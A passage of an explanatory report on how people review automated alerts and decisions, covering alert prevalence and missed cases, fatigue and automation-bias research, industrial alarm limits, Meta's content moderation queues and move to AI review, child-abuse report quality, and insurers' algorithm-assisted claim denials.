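| Share of alerts that are bad | Cost of a miss compared with a false pursuit | Bad cases caught | Harmless cases pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
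| 50% | equal | 84% | 16% |
| 2% | equal | 17% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 10 times | 58% | 4% |
| 2% | 49 times | 84% | 16% |

The reviewer in the second row is as skilled and alert as the one in the first, but misses five out of six bad cases. Wolfe's volunteers still found 60 percent of the weapons at 2 percent prevalence, so their readiness to report a weapon fell much less than it should under the formula when both mistakes are equally bad.

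At the bank whose software raises 800 true and 99,990 false alerts a month, analysts following the rule would treat the two possibilities evenly only if missing a case were 125 times as bad as investigating one needlessly. Society may well consider a missed laundering network that harmful, but an analyst may not, because pursuing an alert means an extra hour of work and a case closed by mistake is unlikely to be discovered.

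Rest should help reviewers who miss cases because they are tired. But if reviewers miss cases because they correctly expect most alerts to be harmless, neither rest nor training in paying attention will reduce the misses. The organization would have to raise the share of true alerts or make a miss matter more to the reviewer.

Attempts to reduce the prevalence effect support this. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether their answers were right, much as organizations plant test cases in a queue. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as they would if they were demanding less evidence.

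The rational account may not explain every miss, because people whose minds are wandering are not weighing the evidence. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10 or 50 percent of the time. They concluded in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. But boredom with a long run of harmless cases also comes from low prevalence, so raising the share of true cases would be a sensible remedy under either explanation.

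The effect complicates the choice of threshold because the rule for deciding when a review is worth its cost is based on reviewers catching a fixed share of fraud. Suppose a fraud team reads 1,000 alerts a week, 100 of them fraudulent, and catches 80. Its managers then lower the threshold and hire enough people to read 4,000 more alerts a week, which contain another 40 frauds. If reviewers still catch 80 percent, they will stop 112 frauds. But the share of alerts that are fraudulent has dropped from 10 to 2.8 percent, and if this reduces the catch rate below 57 percent, the larger team will stop fewer frauds than the smaller one did.

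Nobody has measured how steeply the catch rate falls in a fraud queue. The company could avoid the problem by keeping the new alerts in a separate queue, so that reviewers of the best alerts still expect to find something. Showing reviewers each alert's score might also work, but it would encourage them to trust the score instead of reading the file.

Air traffic controllers are the best-known exception to the rule that false alerts lead people to ignore true ones. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar records to study 497 warnings that two aircraft were getting too close. Although 47 percent were false, controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore the true ones and no slower to respond to them. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the warning sounded.

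The signal detection account predicts much of this. More than half of the alerts were true and a miss could kill hundreds of people, so controllers had no reason to demand strong evidence. They were already watching the aircraft and could check a warning at a glance. A bank analyst has to open several records to check an alert, and in most banks at least nine alerts in ten are false.

*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* describes a West African system in which 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false. Two true alerts were too few to calculate whether controllers had become less likely to respond to real ones.

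### Long shifts

In older vigilance research, people watched for brief signals and tended to miss rare ones. A reviewer's alert stays on the screen until someone closes it, so a distracted reviewer can look at the file again, while a radar operator may not get a second chance. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction for X-ray images.

Studies of decision fatigue are closer to office work, because they test whether making many decisions in a row makes the later ones worse. In a famous study, judges were more likely to grant parole in the morning or just after a food break, though critics have argued that the effect was overestimated. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* summarizes 23 studies, including one of 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts. In that study, an analyst's forecasts became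 less accurate as the analyst issued more of them in a day.

Such patterns can have other causes. A court may schedule different kinds of cases for the afternoon, and researchers who can choose among many ways of measuring fatigue will often find one that shows an effect. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, avoided both problems. They studied nurses on Sweden's medical advice line, which assigns callers more or less at random to the nurses on duty. A journal approved their plan before they ran the final tests.

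Andersson and colleagues compared nurses finishing a morning shift with nurses starting an afternoon shift at the same time of day. They also compared calls before and after breaks. They expected tired nurses to fall back on their most common answer and to rate cases as more urgent, since that is the safe choice for a nurse who doesn't want to ask more questions. They found neither effect, and in every main test the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect.

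The researchers do not rule out a weaker effect, or one that appears only in some kinds of work. A nurse talks to a different person on every call, while an analyst may close forty nearly identical alerts in a morning. But Ancker and colleagues also found no effect from the number of patients a clinician saw. The evidence that a queue's length alone wears people out is much weaker than the evidence that useless alerts do, so a bank that gives its analysts more breaks without changing the alerts may see little improvement.

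### Following the machine

When real problems are rare, reviewers tend to dismiss the software's warnings, whereas automation bias makes them accept its advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

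| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists lost almost half their accuracy. But the AI was simulated and the researchers chose how often it erred, so the experiment shows how people respond to advice they have learned to trust, not how often a real product misleads doctors.

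Automation bias can lead a person to act on a wrong recommendation, as the radiologists did, or to fail to act because the software gave no warning. An exception queue makes inaction routine for every unflagged case. A bare alert suggests that something is wrong, which counters the reviewer's expectation that nothing is. When the software also drafts a recommendation to close the alert, it loses that effect because the advice agrees with the reviewer's expectation.

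People don't always defer to automated tools. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines the child-abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. A tool introduced in 2016 gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20. It labeled the riskiest as mandatory investigations, which a worker could drop only with a supervisor's approval. A technical fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so the tool displayed wrong scores for some families. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

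Workers investigated 66 percent of reports labeled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those that the fault labeled by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. After investigators visited the families, the county offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

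The workers probably did not know that the scores were wrong. But they had the phone call and the original records, which still contained the correct history, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both the information and the experience helped, and they wonder whether workers hired later would do as well. Even so, the workers investigated most of the reports that were labeled by mistake.

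A randomized trial gives stronger evidence that people can use a score without simply following it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 reports to a US child-protection agency. The teams deciding whom to investigate could see a similar risk score for a random selection of families, and they consulted it in at least 73 percent of those decisions. Children in these families later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other families, although the agency investigated no more families overall.

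The teams' written notes suggest that the score drew their attention to other facts, such as recent changes in a family with a troubled history. They did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have alone, but they could not test this directly because letting the software decide was neither legal nor practical.

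Both child-protection systems differ from an exception queue in ways that probably helped the workers. They considered every report the software scored, not just the ones it flagged, and investigated 30 to 45 percent of them, so serious cases did not surprise them. In the trial, about five people discussed each report. An analyst working alone through 100 alerts, nearly all harmless, has none of these advantages.

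Evidence about people who review the work of newer AI systems is thinner. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research uses artificial tasks or stays conceptual, leaving a gap between research and practice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people checked the steps an AI agent had taken and missed small errors with large consequences. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

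In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants often felt highly confident after missing a defect that caused no visible failure. They caught 12 of 24 such defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly since the failure. The samples are small, but the results fit the idea that people search harder for defects when they expect to find them, and that a single good result is enough to lower that expectation.

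### How many alarms one person can handle

Oil refineries and chemical plants have tried to set a limit on alarms per operator. The best-known guide is *Alarm Systems* (2024), usually called EEMUA 191 after the association of industrial equipment users that publishes it. According to Emerson, which sells control systems, EEMUA 191 and the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 set the maximum an operator can manage over the long term at 12 new alarms an hour. The figure rests largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the guidance. Process Engineering's *Less equals more plant safety and efficiency* cites a stricter guideline of six an hour.

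A low average alarm rate does not protect operators from sudden bursts, so the standards also define an alarm flood. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example, and treats the flood as over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Floods occur when something has gone wrong in the plant, just when the operator most needs to know which alarm matters.

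An Australian gas plant that supplied Melbourne had both frequent routine alarms and an alarm flood before explosions killed two people there in September 1998. Its alarms sounded 300 to 400 times a day, and 8,500 times during one incident, according to HPOG, an oil and gas safety group. Investigators found that operators routinely ignored the alarms. The daily rate was 13 to 17 an hour, only slightly above the recommended maximum if one operator received them all. During the incident, alarms sounded 12 times a minute, about twelve times the rate that counts as a flood.

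Offices have no comparable standard. New York's Part 504 regulation, for example, sets no maximum number of alerts per analyst. Three analysts at CommunityBank of Texas each struggled with about 100 alerts a day, or 12 to 13 an hour, which is almost exactly the industrial limit. That limit is far too high for this work, because an analyst who spends twenty minutes on an alert can read only three an hour. An office would do better to set a minimum time per case, as the US Patent Office does when it allots hours to its examiners.

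A limit on the number of alerts would also ignore how often they are right. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* makes a similar point about control rooms, advising companies to consider more than the number of alarms. An analyst who gets 24 alerts a day, six of them true, has good reason to read each one carefully. If those 24 daily alerts included only one true alert every five days, the workload would be the same but the analyst would have much less reason to look closely. An office standard would need to set a minimum share of true alerts as well as a minimum time for each alert. If a queue fell below that share, the office would need to improve the software or raise the threshold before adding analysts.

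## Content moderation and the ranking of a queue too long to read

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, raised the threshold for its software to remove posts in 2025 and began handing most of its review work to newer AI in 2026.

### One post, three possible outcomes

Suppose a man posts a video on Facebook that mocks a woman he used to work with. Meta's software checks it against the company's rules. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), the software may remove a post automatically when a violation is nearly certain, and it sends less certain cases to a queue for human reviewers. If it finds no violation, the post stays up. The video is already public, so the woman's colleagues can watch it while it waits for a reviewer.

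Users can also bring posts into the system by reporting ones the software missed or appealing the removal of ones it took down. Neither guarantees that a person will review the post. Meta states that software decides on a reported post by itself whenever it can analyze the content.

In 2022, Meta told the Oversight Board, a body it set up to rule on its moderation decisions, that it made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. Checking each one for a minute would take more than 200,000 people working eight hours a day, so Meta could not review them all by hand. The Board pointed out that even software with 99 percent accuracy would make a million mistakes a day.

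### Which posts people read first

Meta's reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them harmless. Meta now ranks the queue by severity (how much harm a post could do), virality (how fast it is spreading) and the likelihood that it breaks the rules. Meta does not give a formula, but the simplest one would multiply the three, the way a fraud team multiplies the chance of fraud by the money at stake. The numbers below are invented.

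| Post | Harm per view | Expected further views | Chance of a violation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to attack a shop | 100 | 2,000 | 40% | 80,000 |
| Insult to a celebrity | 1 | 100,000 | 60% | 60,000 |
| Video mocking the colleague | 1 | 200 | 80% | 160 |

The video comes last even though it is the most likely violation. If 1,500 posts enter the queue each day and the team can review 1,000, it will probably not get to the video that day, and the next day new posts will rank above it. The video's expected further views fall because most people who would watch it already have. After a week, a review would prevent almost no harm, so the company loses little by dropping the video from the queue unreviewed. In its account of the ranking, Meta does not mention posts that never reach a reviewer.

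Ranking prevents more harm than reading posts in order of arrival, but it puts people whose abusers have small audiences at a disadvantage. A woman whose abuser reaches 200 viewers may care more about them than a celebrity does about 100,000 strangers, and a view count doesn't measure that. A platform could reserve some review hours for low-ranked reports from the people a post targets.

### Posts that waited because of who wrote them

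Meta also ran a queue that protected prominent users. In the cross-check program, if the software flagged a post by someone on a special list, the post stayed up until further human review. Most other users' flagged posts came down immediately. Meta said in *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* that the program was meant to avoid wrongly removing legitimate posts.

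Meta used two levels of automation. Its software removed an ordinary user's post without prior review, and the user could appeal afterward. For a listed user, the software removed a post only if a person approved. Requiring approval therefore helped the listed user at the expense of anyone the post harmed before the review. Unlike a bank that holds a suspicious payment until someone reviews it, Meta left the suspect post up while it waited.

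The Oversight Board published its findings on Meta's cross-check program in December 2022. Decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average, partly because Meta sometimes selected more posts than its reviewers could handle. One post waited over seven months, according to The Verge Today's *Meta oversight board cross check program report recommendations* (2022). The backlog also delayed a decision on nude pictures that the Brazilian footballer Neymar had posted of a woman who accused him of rape. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* cites disclosures by the whistleblower Frances Haugen that the program covered millions of accounts and allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have removed.

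A second review is easy to defend for posts by journalists or political candidates, since a wrong removal can silence them at a critical moment, but the Board found that Meta chose many of the listed users for business reasons and that journalists had no clear way onto the list. Listed users' posts also went to reviewers who could apply every exception in the rules, while ordinary users' posts seldom reached those reviewers. Meta could not show the Board that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than its normal ones.

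The Board recommended hiding the most harmful flagged posts during review and hiring enough reviewers to match the volume. Hiding a post for a day would work like a short hold on a payment.

### Removing fewer posts

On January 7, 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its filters would focus on illegal and severe violations. For lesser ones, Meta would wait for someone to report a post. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes him as saying that Meta would also require "much higher confidence" before removing anything. Under this policy, the woman in the video would probably have to find and report it herself.

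Meta estimated in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It was removing millions of posts a day, so at least 200,000 removals a day may have been wrong. By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved the number of mistakes in the United States, and by August *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 percent.

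Meta also removed far fewer posts. According to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025), Meta took down 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier, and acted on 5.1 million for bullying, down from 7.9 million. SMEX, a digital-rights group, objects that Meta made fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations. The objection is plausible because a company that removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, can halve its mistakes by removing 500 posts, 75 of them wrongly, without becoming more accurate.

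The precision of the removals is a fairer test. Meta's estimate for December 2024 implies 80 to 90 percent. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives more than 90 percent for Facebook and more than 87 percent for Instagram, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91 and 92 percent. So accuracy probably improved, but by much less than the drop in mistakes suggests.

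The effect on what users see is harder to judge. Meta reports prevalence, a sample-based estimate of the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. The table shows the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, including figures from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
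| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More such posts, and its efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely a change in how reviewers label samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figure tripled in 18 months, but Meta changed how it measured it during that period, so the best evidence about the policy is the increase of 30 to 50 percent from late 2024 to early 2025. Meta itself attributed part of that increase to the new approach. Bullying on Facebook rose only slightly, from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent.

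Prevalence shows the effect on hateful posts less clearly, because Meta loosened its hate-speech rules at the same time and posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations. EFF, another digital-rights group, condemned the changes as selective, especially in allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. The Center for Countering Digital Hate warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that enforcement could stop in 97 percent of key policy areas. In the first quarter, removals fell by about half for hateful conduct and a third for bullying, but they did not stop.

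### Handing the review to AI

Meta then moved to replace much of its human review. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), it announced that software would take the lead wherever it consistently beat existing methods in tests. People would still write the rules, train and check the software, and make high-stakes decisions such as final appeals over disabled accounts.

The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Meta wanted AI to handle more than 90 percent of the review workload for certain content formats by the end of the year. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that AI was already doing half of all content review in June. Its headline applies the 90 percent to staff rather than workload, and the two shares can differ widely. Suppose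 the hardest tenth of cases take five minutes each and the rest take one minute. If software handled all the easy cases, people would have 90 percent fewer cases but only 64 percent less work.

Many of Meta's staff and contractors have lost their jobs. *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Telus, a contractor, laid off 2,062 workers in Barcelona in 2025 after its contract with Meta ended. A union has asked a court to cancel the layoffs, which it calls retaliation against workers for exercising their rights. The layoffs came before the 2026 rollout, so they are not clear evidence that AI took those jobs. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian report from November 2026 in which a Meta employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

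In Meta's early tests, one AI system found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The average gain is much smaller. Meta told the Guardian that the new systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and find 10 percent more violations (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). If human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly, the AI would remove 1,077, 990 of them correctly, and precision would rise from 90 to 92 percent.

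Even a small gain is worth having across millions of posts, and AI is faster and spares people from looking at disturbing material. The new systems also cover the languages of 98 percent of people online, whereas Meta previously covered around 80 languages. Yet Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI struggles with nuance, particularly outside English, and often removes posts it shouldn't. Both accounts could be true if easy cases in common languages raised the average while results in smaller languages got worse. Only separate figures for each language would show whether this happened.

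Meta also claims consistency as an advantage of AI, but faulty software repeats the same mistake everywhere at once, whereas human moderators' mistakes vary. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives.

Such errors make appeals more important. When Meta announced its new policy in January 2025, it promised to add staff to review appeals. By November 2026, its employees were saying that users found it harder to get wrong decisions fixed. No workforce could make 100 million first decisions a day, which is a strong reason to automate them, but it does not justify cutting the far smaller number of people who correct the software's mistakes.

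Estimating the prevalence of violations also requires independent people. Meta said in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI to help with these estimates. If that AI misses the same violations as the AI that removes posts, the estimates will leave them out too.

### Reports that fill someone else's queue

When online companies become aware of child sexual abuse material, US law requires them to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to police around the world. The companies' reports therefore form a queue at NCMEC and then another for the police. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. NCMEC identified some 53,000, or one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

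Amazon scanned public web data for abuse images before using the data to train AI, and reported 1,098,047 possible matches. It later had people review the matches, who confirmed only 4,376 and found that the other 99.6 percent were false (Amazon 2026). Amazon had scanned billions of items, so its false-positive rate was at most about 0.05 percent, but abuse images were so rare in the data that almost every alert was wrong.

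The company had chosen this trade-off. It told Bloomberg that it used an "over-inclusive threshold", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). A low threshold is sensible for cleaning training data, because Amazon loses almost nothing by discarding a harmless picture. It is a poor threshold for reports to the authorities, because it hid the 4,376 real cases among more than a million false ones. None of the reports gave police a location or a suspect. At one minute per image and $30 an hour, about a dozen people could have checked them all in a year for roughly $550,000.

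Other companies' reports were hard to use for different reasons. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC complains of quality problems in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's 11 million reports. Police could not act on over 80 percent of the Snapchat reports on which they gave feedback.

Meta uses software to identify users who are probably children but claim to be adults. A software score is not enough for a judge to let police request an account's records. Meta (2026) acknowledged, in a letter to the committee's chairman, Senator Chuck Grassley, that police could not get this permission for some of its reports because the reports did not adequately explain why it thought a user was a minor. Meta now includes users' profile descriptions and at least 30 messages of conversation in text-based reports.

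Grouping related reports can shrink the queue without discarding evidence. In March 2024, Meta began bundling reports about the same viral image. Yiota Souras of NCMEC told Congress that total reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, although the bundles still contained information on every reported user and incident.

Reports can also reach the wrong queue because of an intermediary's error. Meta and NCMEC agreed in 2025 to stop sending one category of less urgent reports directly to the police units that specialize in crimes against children. According to Meta, NCMEC kept sending those reports to the units until January 2026 because of a coding error, and fixing it cut the number of reports the units received on matters other than abuse images by about 45 percent.

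Outside pressure sped up the fixes. When NCMEC complained that TikTok routinely reported material unrelated to child exploitation, TikTok replied that it had other priorities and could not commit to a date for fixing the problem. Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies in April 2026. By August, TikTok had significantly reduced these reports and Amazon had people checking matches from the public web before reporting them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

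## Human sign-off on automated insurance denials

US health insurers usually need a doctor to deny a claim on medical grounds, whereas Meta's software can remove a post without a person's involvement. Many states require one of the insurer's own doctors to review the claim first. Insurers have automated much of the work leading up to that decision, and reporters, senators and patients accuse some of them of having doctors sign denials without reviewing the claims.

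### Why approvals are automatic

In the fall of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for the insurer, signed the refusal. A second Cigna doctor upheld it because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency, though only such a test could have produced one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. ProPublica and the Capitol Forum describe the case in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023).

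Cigna received Van Terheyden's claim after the test, but for expensive care, insurers often require prior authorization, which means the patient's doctor must ask before treating. In both cases, software can almost immediately approve a claim or request that fits the insurer's rules. Traditionally, a nurse screens the others and a medical director decides. Patients can appeal a denial to the insurer and then, under many plans, to an independent reviewer. On the scale of automation, approvals are at level 7 or above, while denials are at level 5 because they need a person's consent.

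Human sign-off on denials protects patients, since a wrong approval costs the insurer money but a wrong denial can leave someone without care. But the insurer has a financial incentive to deny care. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the panel's Democratic majority staff, draws on 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. CVS estimated in 2022 that automatically approving up to 174,000 inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or $76 each. Its 225,000 denials of such admissions had saved $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each.

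### Fifty denials in ten seconds

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", lists tests and treatments with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers each one appropriate. The software can approve payment if the diagnosis code on a claim matches the list, and otherwise sends the claim to a medical director for denial. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said.

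According to Cigna's internal records, its doctors signed off on more than 300,000 automated denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average pace.

The speed made reviews cost almost nothing, so small denials became profitable. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed the system, explained that Cigna used to pay many cheap claims because reviewing them cost more than paying them. In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying every claim for a nerve test that cost a few hundred dollars. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said an ordinary denial cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna would have lost money by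 reviewing these claims properly.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and pointed out that PxDx reviews happen after the patient has received care. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and describes PxDx as a way to speed up approvals. It says its doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Even in Cigna's account, the doctor does not consult the patient's full medical record.

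Muney argues that the list only picks out claims that Cigna has a right to deny, and that unnecessary tests make insurance more expensive for everyone. That may be true of many of the 300,000 claims. But Cigna told van Terheyden that his test was medically unnecessary, and a missing or mismatched code cannot establish that. If the problem is the code, software could return the claim for correction without involving a doctor. Medicare and Medicaid have a system that automatically stops payments on wrongly coded claims, but it does not reject them on medical grounds.

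Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed their main claim for benefits but let part of the case continue, partly because Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports. The ruling did not decide whether the reviews were lawful. The surviving claims allege that Cigna breached its duty to plan members and competed unfairly. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed an October 29 deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and the court had set a trial for November 30, 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

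### Turning the dial

EviCore, a Cigna subsidiary, decides prior authorization requests for more than 100 insurers, whose plans cover about 100 million people. Its algorithm can approve a request but cannot deny one. According to an investigation by ProPublica and the Capitol Forum, EviCore can still use the algorithm to change the number of denials.

According to five former employees, the algorithm estimates each request's chance of approval, and EviCore can change the score below which requests go to its nurses and doctors. Some insiders called this setting "the dial". The table shows how changing it affects 1,000 invented requests, assuming the scores accurately predict the reviewers' decisions. Of these requests, 700 score at least 95 percent, 200 score between 75 and 95 percent (averaging 85), and 100 score below 75 percent (averaging 50).

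| Requests go to review if they score below | Reviewed | Denied | Share of all requests denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100 | 50 | 5% |
| 95% | 300 | 80 | 8% |

Turning the dial from 75 to 95 raises denials by 60 percent, although the reviewers and their medical guidelines stay the same. The increase alone doesn't show whether the extra 30 denials are all correct, meaning the lower setting let unnecessary care through, or include mistakes that patients would not have faced at the lower setting.

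An insurer that counted only its own costs would send requests to a doctor for review even when a denial was very unlikely. A heart catheterization costs about $3,500. One EviCore doctor said her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, or one every four minutes. If those four minutes cost $10, a review saves the insurer money on average whenever the chance of a denial exceeds 0.3 percent. This calculation leaves out the patient's wait and the hours the treating doctor spends on paperwork.

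Some of EviCore's contracts also let it gain directly from lower spending. If an insurer expects to spend $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore holds the cost below that, EviCore keeps or shares the difference. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told the reporters that changing the number of manual reviews did not appear to break any standard. He was more troubled by contracts that reward lower spending, because the law requires an objective evaluation of each request.

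Cigna replied on EviCore's behalf that EviCore uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval" and relies on current medical evidence. It added that the teams who build the algorithms and negotiate contracts work separately from the reviewers. These statements are compatible with the former employees' account, since an algorithm that only approves requests still determines how many others could be denied.

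Little John Cupp, an Ohio man, died of cardiac arrest after EviCore twice refused his doctor's request for a heart catheterization. His family sued EviCore and UnitedHealthcare but later dropped both from the case. Three of four experts ProPublica consulted thought the procedure was appropriate, while the fourth would have started with the cheaper stress test that EviCore approved. Regulators have done little more than the courts. Connecticut, for example, fined EviCore $16,000 after finding more than 77 violations in 196 of its files.

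### When a prediction becomes a target

After a hospital stay, many older patients need weeks of nursing or therapy in a skilled nursing facility. Medicare Advantage, the private plans that replace traditional Medicare for more than half of eligible people, covers much of this care. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum bought in 2020, manages such care for insurers. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care a new patient will need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others.

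The Senate report describes a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019 with a predicted stay of 16.6 days. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day. Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, quote a patient advocate who said such predictions were supposed to be suggestions but became "a hard-and-fast rule" in practice.

The staff's performance goals help explain why. Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted days, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, relies here on STAT's reporting from internal documents. For a stay of 16.6 days, 1 percent is four hours. Even if the target applied to an employee's average, letting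 one patient stay five days longer would mean sending others home about five days earlier in total. Employees would then have reason to follow the prediction even when they disagreed with it, so automation bias is not needed to explain their compliance.

UnitedHealthcare denied 1.4 percent of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6 percent in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. Its denial rate for all post-acute care, which also includes rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, rose from 8.7 to 22.7 percent over the same period, while its rate for all prior authorization requests barely changed.

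The timing suggests that naviHealth's management contributed more to the increase than its algorithm, nH Predict, did. UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict in July 2019, but most of the increase came after it decided in 2021 to move post-acute care to naviHealth. UnitedHealthcare told the senators that nH Predict did not decide admissions, although STAT reported that it had influenced them. Other software may have contributed. In early tests of a separate model for sorting requests, reviewers worked faster and denied more. The company attributed the additional denials to evidence that earlier reviews had missed.

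The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in 2023. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The court ruled that federal law blocked several of the state-law claims, but it let a claim for breach of contract proceed. In its plan documents, UnitedHealthcare had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions.

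The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, on its AI Review Board, and on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend post-acute care. It does not require the company to reveal the source code. UnitedHealth maintains that the case rests on a "faulty premise" because nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. But if staff faced discipline for departing from the prediction, the records on incentives will be better evidence of who decided than the code would be.

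The plaintiffs also seek the extra premium that customers allegedly paid for a service they did not get (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to certify a class, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*).

### What appeals can reveal

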